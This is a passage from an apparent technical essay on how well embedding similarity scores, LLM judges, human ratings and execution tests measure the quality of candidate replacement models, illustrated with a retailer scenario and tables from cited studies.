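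Now suppose the better candidate also writes in a style that lowers its score by 0.02 on every answer. Averaging doesn't remove this error, because it is always in the same direction. The worse candidate will almost certainly score higher, and adding more questions makes that wrong result more certain.

In *MedMeta* (2026), average scores hid a consistent failure. The benchmark asks models to write the conclusion of a medical meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Six model set-ups did this under several conditions, including one called Negated-RAG that led them to false conclusions. Their average BERTScore was 0.842 with the right evidence and 0.843 in the negated condition. Four of the six scored slightly higher when their conclusions were false.

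Item-level agreement matters whenever a developer uses the score on single answers, for example to reject those below a threshold or to train a router. Hijazi, Mollá and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Biomedical Query-Focused Summarisation*, measured it on answers from BioASQ, a yearly competition in biomedical question answering. Judges had the known correct answer in front of them and rated each system's answer from 1 to 5 for precision, recall, repetition and readability. The figures below are rank correlations with those ratings:

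| | Precision | Recall | Repetition | Readability | Average of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.412 | 0.271 | 0.129 | 0.164 | 0.244 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.420 | 0.264 | 0.208 | 0.154 | 0.262 |
| GPT-3.5 as judge | 0.370 | 0.298 | 0.232 | 0.123 | 0.256 |
| GPT-3.5, trained on human ratings | 0.537 | 0.352 | 0.516 | 0.295 | 0.425 |

BERTScore matched human ratings best on whether the answer's content was in the known answer, which is close to what its formula measures. Its precision component did better than F1 on this criterion, at 0.489. BERTScore barely reflected how easy the answer was to read.

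Range restriction probably lowers these correlations too. Hijazi and colleagues had access only to ratings of their own group's entries, which ranked from the middle to the top of the competition. They warn that the results may not hold for poor systems.

### Choosing the better of two answers

A fairer test for a replacement decision gives both models the same question and asks which answer is better. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *HREF*, collected 438 instructions with human-written answers and compared four models' answers to each with the answer from Llama 3.1 405B. Four people judged each of the 1,752 pairs. The table shows how often each method agreed with the majority of three of those people, in percent:

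| | All tasks | Brainstorming | Open questions | Fact checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 48.2 | 46.3 | 49.5 | 45.3 |
| Always the shorter answer | 53.2 | 43.8 | 61.6 | 57.8 |
| ROUGE | 60.3 | 52.4 | 57.3 | 70.3 |
| Embedding similarity | 62.5 | 48.4 | 60.5 | 71.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B as judge | 66.2 | 65.3 | 58.5 | 69.0 |
| The same judge, shown the human-written answer | 67.9 | 62.5 | 55.3 | 64.0 |
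| The fourth person | 67.0 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 71.0 |

Embedding similarity's agreement with human ratings was about three quarters of the way from chance to the level at which people agree with each other. It did as well as a person on fact checking, where a right answer is likely to contain the same facts as the reference. It was hardly better than chance on brainstorming, where good answers can have nothing in common. On open questions such as "Do tomatoes contain MSG?", always picking the shorter answer matched human ratings better than embedding similarity did.

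A better encoder might improve these results. Lyu and colleagues used RoBERTa-large, which had no training in comparing texts.

When Lyu and colleagues replaced the human-written references with answers from GPT-4 Turbo, embedding similarity agreed with human ratings more often. They attribute this to style, since model-written answers resemble each other more than they resemble human writing. A reference in the same style as both answers removes one source of noise from the comparison. This gives some support for using a reference model's answers, but only when both answers being compared are equally close to the reference in style. For every LLM judge, however, human-written references worked better.

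Chang and colleagues reported 74.2% agreement with people for BLEU, and comparable results for BERTScore, but their test was easier than the one that produced the 62.5% here. They removed every pair that the user had called a tie, and in their data the longer answer won 65.1% of the time. Lyu and colleagues kept ties and chose their pairs so that the answers being compared were longer than Llama's as often as they were shorter. Always picking the longer answer agreed with people only 43.1% of the time on those pairs. Length probably explains part of BLEU's success, because BLEU penalises answers shorter than the reference, and Chang and colleagues found that it needs this penalty to reach its high agreement with people.

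Chang and colleagues also found evidence for the score by training a model on it, rather than using it to choose between finished answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to write answers with a higher BERTScore against five references, most of them written by other language models. The model's average on four instruction-following benchmarks rose from 34.3 to 44.2, about the same as after training with a model built to predict human preferences (44.1). If the score had mostly rewarded superficial likeness, the gain should have been smaller. But language models graded those benchmarks, and they may also give higher grades to answers in the style of the references.

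### Language models as judges

A developer can ask a language model to grade the answers instead of computing a similarity score, but in the SemScore test this made little difference overall. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, the only judge that could grade all twelve models without grading itself, had a tau of 0.840, just below BERTScore's 0.848.

GPT-4 did better as a judge among the good models. Aynetdinov and Akbik left out its own answers, and it put ten of the remaining eleven models in exactly the order that people did, including the four best. Its one mistake was a large one: it ranked Alpaca last, although people had placed it sixth of the eleven. (These ranks imply a tau of 0.82, a little lower than the published 0.855.)

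On the BioASQ answers, an untrained judge and BERTScore again agreed with human ratings almost equally, at 0.256 and 0.262. Asking GPT-3.5 to explain its reasoning didn't help, and showing it six graded examples lowered its agreement to 0.216. Only training on human ratings, or giving GPT-4 the trained model's grades along with other measures, produced a clear lead.

Newer medical studies show a larger lead for LLM judges. *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* (2026) had people mark models' short answers to medical questions and compared each model's share of correct answers with its automatic scores. The correlation was 0.978 for an LLM judge and 0.802 for BERTScore. When only the models' rankings were compared, the correlations were 0.982 and 0.715. The judge had an advantage because it marked answers correct or incorrect, as the people did, while BERTScore measured similarity.

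In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians and an LLM judge applied the same grading criteria to 150 clinical intake notes, 50 from each of three models. On one of the study's two datasets, the correlation between the physicians' and the judge's scores ranged from 0.664 to 0.862, depending on the criteria. These correlations are much higher than the BioASQ figures, but part of the agreement may come from differences between the three models rather than between individual notes.

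Judges have their own biases. All four judges in Lyu and colleagues' test strongly preferred model-written answers to human-written ones in direct comparisons. Judges may also favour longer answers. Lyu and colleagues measured this as how much more often a judge chose the longer answer than the shorter one. Llama 3.1 70B had the smallest difference, and showing it the human-written answer reduced the difference to 1.4%.

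A judge can also reintroduce the bias towards the reference model. In *Sustainability via LLM Right-sizing*, Haase, Mendling and colleagues (2025) asked whether small models are good enough for ten office tasks, such as writing minutes and summarising a policy. Three language models graded the outputs of eleven models. Haase and colleagues expected the judges to accept answers more readily when they resembled the judges' own, and treated this as the basis of the method. All three judges were also among the eleven candidates, and one of them, GPT-4o, had the most consistently strong results. Its answers may well have been that good, but this design can't separate quality from likeness to the judges. The finding that the smaller Gemma 3 and Phi-4 did well on most tasks is more convincing, since neither was a judge.

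### Errors in human ratings

Aynetdinov and Akbik added human grades for GPT-4, gpt-3.5-turbo, LLaMA and Alpaca. One expert did most of this grading, and a second expert checked a sample. gpt-3.5-turbo came second in the human ranking but fourth under both SemScore and BERTScore. Its second place therefore depends largely on one person's judgement.

Disagreement between raters limits how strongly any score can correlate with their ratings. If two people's ratings of the same answers correlate at 0.5, a perfect measure of quality would correlate with one person's ratings at only √0.5 ≈ 0.71. A score that correlates with that person's ratings at 0.35 would then correlate with quality itself at 0.35 / 0.71 ≈ 0.49. These figures assume the raters' errors are random. Averaging several people's ratings raises the limit.

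Errors that raters share are more serious, because hiring more raters doesn't remove them. Many people like long answers, as the results from Chatbot Arena suggest, and a confident style can hide mistakes, as it did with the models trained to imitate ChatGPT described earlier. Raters may also lack the facts. Lyu and colleagues showed their annotators the instruction and the two answers but not the human-written answer. One instruction asks for the five most cited AI papers of 2022, and few people could check such a list in the three minutes an annotation took on average.

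Raters can also overlook instructions. The myca.ai prompt included instructions to write at most four sentences and not to simply list tasks. The published sample from Vicuna, the best-rated small model, has nine sentences and consists largely of lists, and GPT-4's sample has six sentences. The paper doesn't give the ratings for these two samples, but the average ratings suggest that raters didn't penalize such lapses heavily.

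Casey and colleagues, who had to replace the model behind a customer-support system, report that three of their developers disagreed about individual answers. One question was, "My husband is a pensioner, am I affected by the benefits cap?" The model answered no, but according to the source text, the cap may still apply if one partner is below pension age. One developer misread the text and marked the answer correct, another marked it incorrect, and the third called it irrelevant.

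Another disagreement was about incomplete lists. The developers first tried counting an omission as an error only if it would cause the user a problem, but this left too many unclear cases. They settled on a stricter rule that when a question asks for a list, an answer missing any item is wrong. The retailer needs to make the same kind of choice before anyone starts rating, because the rule may affect how well the score agrees with the ratings.

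### Calibrating a score on a rated sample

In a framework published in 2026, Casey and colleagues assume that every automatic check makes mistakes, and they measure how many. Their system answers questions from a set of documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Its model, Claude 3 Haiku, was about to be withdrawn, and they had eleven possible replacements.

Three assessors graded a random sample of the models' answers without seeing the verdicts of the automatic checks. Comparing the two gives a pair of rates for each check: the share of correct answers that it accepts (the true positive rate, *T*) and the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false positive rate, *F*). On a test set of customer-service questions, the estimates were:

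| Check | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A language model compares the answer with the source documents | 90.5% | 37.5% |
| A language model compares the answer with a gold answer | 85.7% | 50.0% |
| Correctness score from RAGAS, an evaluation toolkit | 76.2% | 68.8% |
| Relevance score from RAGAS | 81.0% | 81.2% |

The relevance score accepted wrong answers as often as correct ones, so a high pass rate on it is not evidence that the answers are correct. The best check still accepted more than a third of the wrong answers, though with only 14 wrong answers in the sample, the 90% interval for that rate runs from 19% to 58%.

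The retailer can calibrate a similarity score in the same way once it has chosen a cut-off, ideally on different answers from those it uses to measure the rates. If a share *θ* of a model's answers is correct, the check will accept a share *q*:

*q* = *θT* + (1 − *θ*)*F*

Solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (*q* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*)

Suppose the cut-off accepts 80% of good answers and 60% of bad ones, and 78% of the candidate's answers pass. The estimated share of good answers is then (0.78 − 0.60) / (0.80 − 0.60) = 90%. If the cut-off really accepts 85% of good answers, the estimate drops to 72%. For a check that accepts 95% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, the same five-point error would lower an estimate of 90% only to 85%. Calibration shows when a score barely separates good answers from bad ones, but it can't make the score separate them better.

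Casey and colleagues instead calculate the probability that each answer is correct given the check's verdict, starting from the assumption that correct and wrong answers are equally likely. This assumption pulls every estimate towards 50%. Their best check accepted 81.9% of the answers from one candidate, Qwen3-32B, and they estimate that 60.8% were correct, while the formula above gives 84%. In the rated sample, which mixed answers from all the models, 40 of 54 (74%) were correct, so 60.8% looks too low for one of the better candidates.

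Their formula still shows which of two models is better, but it understates the difference. With the rates for their best check, it shrinks a real difference to about 30% of its size, so a loss of six percentage points would look like about two. A retailer that used a two-point margin in a non-inferiority test could mistakenly accept a much worse model.

Their handling of uncertainty is more useful. They draw many plausible values for the two rates, with a wider spread when the rated sample is small, and recalculate the difference between the models each time. The resulting interval reflects the limited number of both ratings and test questions, and the same procedure works with the other formula. Casey and colleagues kept only models whose whole interval lay above zero. This is stricter than non-inferiority, and it eliminated Gemma 3 27B even though its estimated difference from Claude 3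 Haiku was slightly positive. They chose Qwen3-32B as the main replacement and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for tasks that involve files.

They also counted "I don't know" answers separately, because they prefer them to confident wrong answers. A similarity score would probably be low for "I don't know" and high for a fluent wrong answer, so the retailer should remove the "I don't know" answers before calibrating.

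The method assumes that the check makes the same share of mistakes on every model. Casey and colleagues consider this reasonable because their check compares answers with correct information. The assumption is much less reasonable when the check measures similarity to a reference model's answers. A candidate trained on the retailer's log will repeat more of the reference model's errors in the same words, so more of its wrong answers will pass than another candidate's. The retailer therefore needs a rated sample from each candidate. It also needs people to grade the reference model's answers, because each is identical to its own reference and would always pass.

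The sample must also contain enough wrong answers. Casey and colleagues dropped one of their three test sets because the models had made too few mistakes on it to measure the false positive rate. If 5% of the candidate's answers are bad, a random sample of 400 will contain only about 20 bad ones.

The score's usefulness to the retailer then depends on its item-level correlation with the ratings. The retailer can use the rated sample to learn how well the score predicts a rating, apply the prediction to all the unrated answers and correct for its average error. If there are many more unrated answers than rated ones, a score with correlation *r* reduces the number of ratings needed for the same precision to about 1 − *r*² times the original number. With the highest correlation between physicians and a judge, 0.862, about 103 ratings would give the same precision as 400 ratings without the score.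 On the BioASQ answers, BERTScore's correlation with the combined human rating was 0.391, and at that level the retailer would still need about 339 ratings.

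## How the score compares with task completion

People who rate answers disagree with each other and overlook mistakes. When a model writes code, a developer can largely avoid both problems by running tests, which check the code's output on inputs with known results. That makes code the clearest case for comparing similarity scores with task completion.

Suppose the retailer asks for a function that decides whether a customer can still return an item, given the number of whole days since purchase:

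| | Function body | Day 20 | Day 30 | Day 31 | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | `return days <= 30` | True | True | False | Pass |
| Candidate A | `return days < 30` | True | False | False | Fail |
| Candidate B | `return days in range(31)` | True | True | False | Pass |

Candidate A differs from the reference by one character but rejects customers on the last day. Candidate B looks different but behaves the same as the reference, because `range(31)` contains the numbers 0 to 30. A score based on shared text will rank A above B. Embedding similarity probably will too, since a small edit usually changes a text's embedding less than a rewrite does.

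### Similarity scores and test results

For years researchers scored generated code with BLEU, because few datasets came with tests. *Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Bogomolov and colleagues, 2022) compared six such scores, none based on embeddings, with developers' ratings of how helpful the code was. On short Python solutions to Stack Overflow questions, a gap of less than five points out of 100 did not reliably show which of two models the developers preferred. Some papers had used much smaller gaps to claim that one model was better.

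*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) adapts BERTScore to code. It uses a separately trained encoder for each programming language, encodes the instruction along with the code, and leaves most punctuation out of the matching. In the paper's example, the reference code finds an item's position in a list. The first candidate does the same with a different loop, while the second copies the reference's loop but returns only whether the item is there. CodeBERTScore correctly scores the first candidate higher, whereas BLEU scores the second higher.

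They also tested the score on programs by Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, for the problems in HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming tasks with tests. The figures are Kendall's tau between each score and the test results:

| | Java | C++ | Python | JavaScript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.481 | 0.112 | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| METEOR | 0.558 | 0.301 | 0.418 | 0.324 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.553 | 0.327 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

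CodeBERTScore clearly beat BLEU. But METEOR, an older score that matches individual words, did slightly better in Java and JavaScript, so the embeddings added little. The punctuation rule may also cause the score to miss some errors. It keeps arithmetic signs such as `+` but, read literally, drops `<` and `<=`, so candidate A's mistake would affect the score only through the vectors of nearby tokens.

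*On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (Naik, 2024) reports a much weaker relation, using ten models on HumanEval and 257 problems from MBPP, a similar set. Across individual programs, the correlation with passing all the tests was 0.16 for CodeBERTScore and 0.10 for BERTScore. A count of the characters that differ between a program and the reference did slightly better, at 0.19.

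Averages over whole models agreed with the tests much better, as they do with human ratings. On MBPP, average BERTScore put 38 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the tests. Some of the exceptions were serious, however:

| Model on MBPP | BERTScore | CodeBERTScore | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.911 | 0.862 | 80.2% |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 0.910 | 0.857 | 61.9% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.904 | 0.844 | 78.6% |
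| CodeGemma-7B | 0.861 | 0.749 | 49.4% |
| WizardCoder-13B | 0.861 | 0.752 | 1.2% |

CodeGemma and WizardCoder had the same BERTScore, although one solved half the problems and the other almost none. A developer using BERTScore to choose a cheap replacement for GPT-4 would have picked CodeQwen over GPT-3.5-Turbo, even though CodeQwen's solve rate was 17 percentage points lower.

### One wrong edit

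Current encoders still handle code like candidate A's poorly. *ExecRetrieval* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) uses 939 Python tasks. Each has a description, a function that passes its tests, and up to four copies of that function that each contain one small error and fail at least one test. Kapoor and Khan pooled all the functions and checked which had the embedding closest to each description.

Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the best of 23 embedding set-ups, ranked the correct function first 99.3% of the time when the pool contained no faulty copies. That fell to 67.8% with one faulty copy per task and to 33.1% with all of them, compared with 20% for a random choice among the five versions. Across all the set-ups, a faulty copy was at least as close to the description as the correct function was 44.3% of the time, and 48.0% of the time when the error was a wrong comparison, the kind of mistake candidate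 A makes. Adding more errors to the same function made almost no difference, so the small size of a single edit doesn't fully explain the problem.

Kapoor and Khan compared descriptions with code, whereas a developer with a reference answer compares code with code. As with prose, that comparison is difficult when the correct candidate implements the function differently from the reference, as candidate B does. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) had already found that the hardest changes to judge reverse the code's behaviour but leave it relatively close in embedding space.

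In *Lost in the Latent Space* (2026), one kind of rewrite moved embeddings only about half as far when the encoder was good at finding code by its function as when it was bad at it. Using a better encoder should therefore raise candidate B's score, but a developer would still need evidence that the same encoder lowers candidate A's.

In an extreme case, *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) used an older encoder, CodeBERT, and found an average cosine of 0.9988 between functions with a security flaw and their harmless counterparts. The researchers treat a high cosine as a sign that a repair may not have changed what the function does. But if almost every pair scores this high, the cosine can hardly distinguish failed repairs from successful ones.

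### Running both programs

A developer can also run the reference and the candidate on the same inputs and compare what they do. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, did this to test whether models reproduce functions from their training data in a different form. They gave a model the start of a function, let it write the rest, and had a coding agent run the original and the model's version on ten inputs. They defined functional similarity as the share of inputs on which the two behaved identically.

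Over 4,510 Python functions, no cheaper measure had a correlation above 0.53 with functional similarity. Meeus and colleagues then counted two versions as equivalent if they matched on at least 80% of the inputs, which 89 of the functions did. They set each measure's threshold so that it wrongly accepted 1% of the rest, and checked how many of the 89 it found:

| Measure | Equivalent functions found |
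|---|---|
| BLEU | 29% |
| Cosine, Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 27% |
| Cosine, Nomic Embed Code | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B as judge, best prompt | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, best prompt | 68% |

At that threshold the Qwen encoder accepts about 44 functions that behave differently and 24 that are equivalent, so only about a third of its acceptances are correct. Equivalent functions were unusually rare here. The proportion would be higher for two competent models solving the same problem, because they would write equivalent functions far more often. But on these Python functions, embeddings had no real advantage over counting shared word sequences. In the four other languages, embeddings ranked functions somewhat better than BLEU overall, but not consistently at the strict threshold.

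Of the functions that BLEU, a measure of text overlap, flagged as near-copies, 66.9% did not behave like the original, because the overlap was in boilerplate, comments or only part of the code. BLEU also missed 92.2% of the functions that the tests flagged.

### Asking a model whether two programs are equivalent

Running code requires a safe environment and, often, a database or other services. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to judge code without running it. They had five models each write one main answer and ten further samples per problem, for 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL. They assumed that if a model keeps writing programs that do the same thing, its main answer is probably correct.

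They measured agreement in several ways. Two used similarity: the cosine of code embeddings, and CodeBLEU, which adds comparisons of program structure to BLEU. For the others, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. They either counted the share of samples equivalent to the main answer, or sorted all eleven answers into groups of equivalent programs and calculated

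functional entropy = −Σ *P*(*C*) log *P*(*C*)

where *P*(*C*) is the share of answers in group *C*. Entropy is 0 when all the answers are equivalent and rises as they scatter. The table gives AUROC, here the probability that a correct main answer gets a better score than an incorrect one, averaged over the five models:

| | Python | Java | SQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of code embeddings | 0.755 | 0.625 | 0.700 |
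| CodeBLEU | 0.783 | 0.672 | not available |
| Share of equivalent samples | 0.853 | 0.668 | 0.726 |
| Functional entropy | 0.851 | 0.674 | 0.756 |

Asking about behaviour had a clear advantage in Python and a smaller one in SQL, but CodeBLEU did just as well in Java. The entailment models that can separate contradictory sentences were a poor substitute because they put almost all the programs for a problem in one group, regardless of what the programs did. Entropy based on those groups was usually close to chance.

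All these methods compare a model with itself, so a model that repeats the same bug in every sample will look reliable. They also depend on a judge to decide whether samples are equivalent, and *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Uchôa and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity partly influences such judges.

Sun and colleagues collected solutions that people had submitted to programming contests. For each problem, they took two solutions that passed the contest's tests and one that failed, in each of C++, Java and Python. They treated the two passing solutions as equivalent, and a passing solution paired with a failing one as non-equivalent. They then asked nine language models to judge whether pairs from 500 problems were equivalent. OpenAI's o4-mini did best overall. For Python, it correctly judged 80% of the equivalent pairs and 93% of the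 non-equivalent pairs.

o4-mini more often judged non-equivalent pairs of programs "equivalent" when the two programs looked more alike. The rate of these errors had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the similarity of CodeBERT embeddings and 0.70 with CodeBLEU. These figures overstate the effect because they appear, from their p-values, to compare about ten groups of pairs, and averaging within groups removes most of the noise. In a regression on 2,969 individual pairs that controlled for difficulty, length and language, higher CodeBLEU multiplied the odds of an "equivalent" verdict by 1.24, while actual non-equivalence multiplied them by 0.023. So o4-mini responded mainly to what the programs did, but was somewhat biased towards calling similar-looking programs equivalent.

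Problem difficulty had a larger effect on the rate of false "equivalent" verdicts, which rose from 5.5% on the easiest problems to 33.3% on the hardest. A cheap model is also most likely to make mistakes on the hardest problems.

### When one field decides the result

Businesses often pass a model's output to another program that uses only certain fields. Suppose the retailer's bot ends each conversation with a record like this:

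`{"action": "refund", "order": 48213, "amount": 40, "reason": "Jacket returned within 30 days"}`

If the candidate writes 400 instead of 40, the retailer refunds ten times too much. Yet if the other 59 tokens in a 60-token record match perfectly and the wrong amount has a best match of 0.7, BERTScore falls only to 0.995. Different wording in the "reason" field could lower it further without affecting the refund. A better check confirms that the program can read the record, requires an exact match on the action, order and amount, and treats the reason separately.

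In *Balancing Sustainability and Performance*, Ngo-Ho, Chauvin and colleagues (2026), from the consultancy Capgemini and the software company Salesforce, looked for an open model to replace GPT-4o in one step of a deployed agent. That step checks each draft reply before the customer sees it. The most important field in its output is the label: "grounded" if the available information supports the reply, "ungrounded" if not, or "small talk". The system sends grounded replies and tries again when a reply is ungrounded.

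GPT-4o's labels on 1,000 requests served as the standard. It labeled 916 as grounded, 20 as ungrounded and 64 as small talk. A model that labeled everything "grounded" would agree with GPT-4o 91.6% of the time but miss every ungrounded reply.

Ngo-Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by using macro F1, which calculates F1 separately for each label and averages the results. For the model that always says "grounded", precision on that label is 0.916 and recall is 1:

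F1 for "grounded" = 2 × 0.916 × 1 / (0.916 + 1) = 0.956

macro F1 = (0.956 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.319

They also had GPT-5 grade each full response, including the reasons it gave for the label, as 0, 0.5 or 1. These are five of the ten best open models, with GPT-4o for comparison:

| Model | Macro F1 | GPT-5's grade | Energy per request (joules) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1, by definition | 0.978 | 1,499 (estimate) |
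| Qwen3-32B | 0.918 | 0.992 | 2,382 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.917 | 0.956 | 456 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.910 | 0.885 | 335 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.876 | 0.981 | 1,177 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.488 | 0.975 | 2,094 |

GPT-5 graded Phi-4-reasoning almost as highly as it graded GPT-4o, but Phi-4-reasoning had the lowest macro F1 of the ten models. Ngo-Ho and colleagues counted an output as an error if a program couldn't read it, and they attribute lost quality mainly to badly formatted output and unrequested explanations. A judge may overlook a missing bracket that stops the next program from finding the label. Falcon3-7B ranked third on labels but ninth on GPT-5's grades. The paper's overall ranking combines quality, speed and energy, but it measures quality by GPT-5's grade alone, so Phi-4-reasoning's faulty labels have almost no effect on its position.

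A model can have a high macro F1 and still often make the most serious error, labeling an ungrounded reply "grounded". Suppose a model makes this error on eight of the 20 ungrounded replies and matches GPT-4o on everything else. It would agree with GPT-4o on 99.2% of requests and have a macro F1 of 0.915, close to the best in the table, but it would let through 40% of the replies it was supposed to stop. A team choosing a model for this step needs to know its recall on ungrounded replies, and 20 examples are too few to measure that well. Even a model that caught all 20 could have a true miss rate of up to 14%.

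The labels may also be wrong, since they come from an unchecked reference model. GPT-4o's average grade of 0.978 means it lost 22 points over the 1,000 requests, equivalent to 22 entirely wrong responses or 44 partly wrong ones. That is more than the 20 replies it labelled ungrounded. If many of its mistakes were about those replies, its labels would be least reliable for ungrounded replies, which matter most.

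Qwen3-30B-A3B used 70% less energy than the estimate for GPT-4o and matched its labels well, so it is a promising replacement. A person could resolve much of the remaining doubt by reading the 20 ungrounded replies, every request where the two models disagree, and a sample of the requests they both labelled "grounded".

### Small losses over many steps

Ngo-Ho and colleagues tested one step and caution that their results may not extend to planning or using tools. An agent may take 20 steps to finish a task, and a small loss at each step can become a large one by the end. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them, an agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ:

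| Success per step | 1 step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 61% |
| 98% | 98% | 90% | 67% | 36% |

A drop in the per-step success rate from 99% to 98% is hard to detect in a test of single steps, but over 20 steps it lowers the completion rate by about 15 percentage points. To finish 95% of 20-step tasks, an agent needs a success rate of 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%, at each step.

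Both assumptions can make the result too pessimistic. If the agent notices and repairs half of its errors, a 98% success rate per step is effectively 99%, and the agent finishes 82% of its tasks instead of 67%. If its errors all fall in the same few tasks, for example because it fails every step when a customer writes in Welsh, it could fail 2% of steps and still finish 98% of tasks. One error can also make later ones more likely, as when the agent looks up the wrong order and then works from the wrong details.

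An average similarity of 0.98 per step isn't a probability of success, so it can't be used as *p*. The retailer learns more by running whole tasks. It can set up a test order, give the agent a customer's request, and check afterwards that there is exactly one refund, of £40, on the right order. An agent passes if it reaches that end state, whatever steps it took.

### What completion measures miss

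Tests check only the cases that somebody thought to include. Candidate A passes if the retailer tries the returns function on days 10, 20 and 40. According to Naik, MBPP has only three tests per problem on average, and HumanEval has 7.7. The contest labels had faults too. Sun and colleagues examined 72 cases in which o4-mini disagreed with the label and traced 17 of them to problems with the label rather than the model.

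Checks can also be too strict. Given an invalid input, one version of a function may report an error while another returns 0, and both may be acceptable. Meeus and colleagues set their threshold at 80% of inputs to allow for such differences. Their method is also slow, taking about two minutes for each Python function and five for each Rust function. Checking 2,000 Python functions would take 67 hours of agent time, and about 10% of the runs would be inconclusive.

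A check on the end state may miss side effects. The agent could refund the right order but also email the customer three times, read another customer's records or delete a note. Meeus and colleagues guard against this by comparing files written, calls to other services and changes to stored data, as well as the function's result. The retailer would also have to list what the agent must leave alone.

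The customer may also get the refund along with a rude or confusing message, which the order record won't show. Many tasks, such as summarizing a meeting or giving advice on choosing a jacket, have no end state to check. The answer can be accurate and still useless to the person who asked, so a person or a model has to grade it.

### Where similarity adds information

A program that fails its tests may still save a programmer time if it needs only a small correction. Naik measured this editing effort as the number of characters that must change to turn the program into the reference, and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between this number and CodeBERTScore. They agree partly because both compare the program with the same reference. The character count may also overstate the effort, since a programmer would repair candidate B's function in its existing style. Still, similarity can help separate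 programs that need a small fix from those that need to be rewritten.

Embeddings are also good at finding relevant material. In Kapoor and Khan's test, Gemini Embedding 2 put the correct function among the first ten results for every description, though it often ranked a faulty copy first. A developer can use embeddings to find ten candidates, then run tests to choose among them.

Similarity can also help reviewers notice differences that the tests don't cover. If two functions both pass but look very different, one may be much harder to read or maintain. If two refund conversations reach the same end state but their messages have very different embeddings, a reviewer can check whether the candidate was rude, left out a warning or just found a shorter way to say the same thing.
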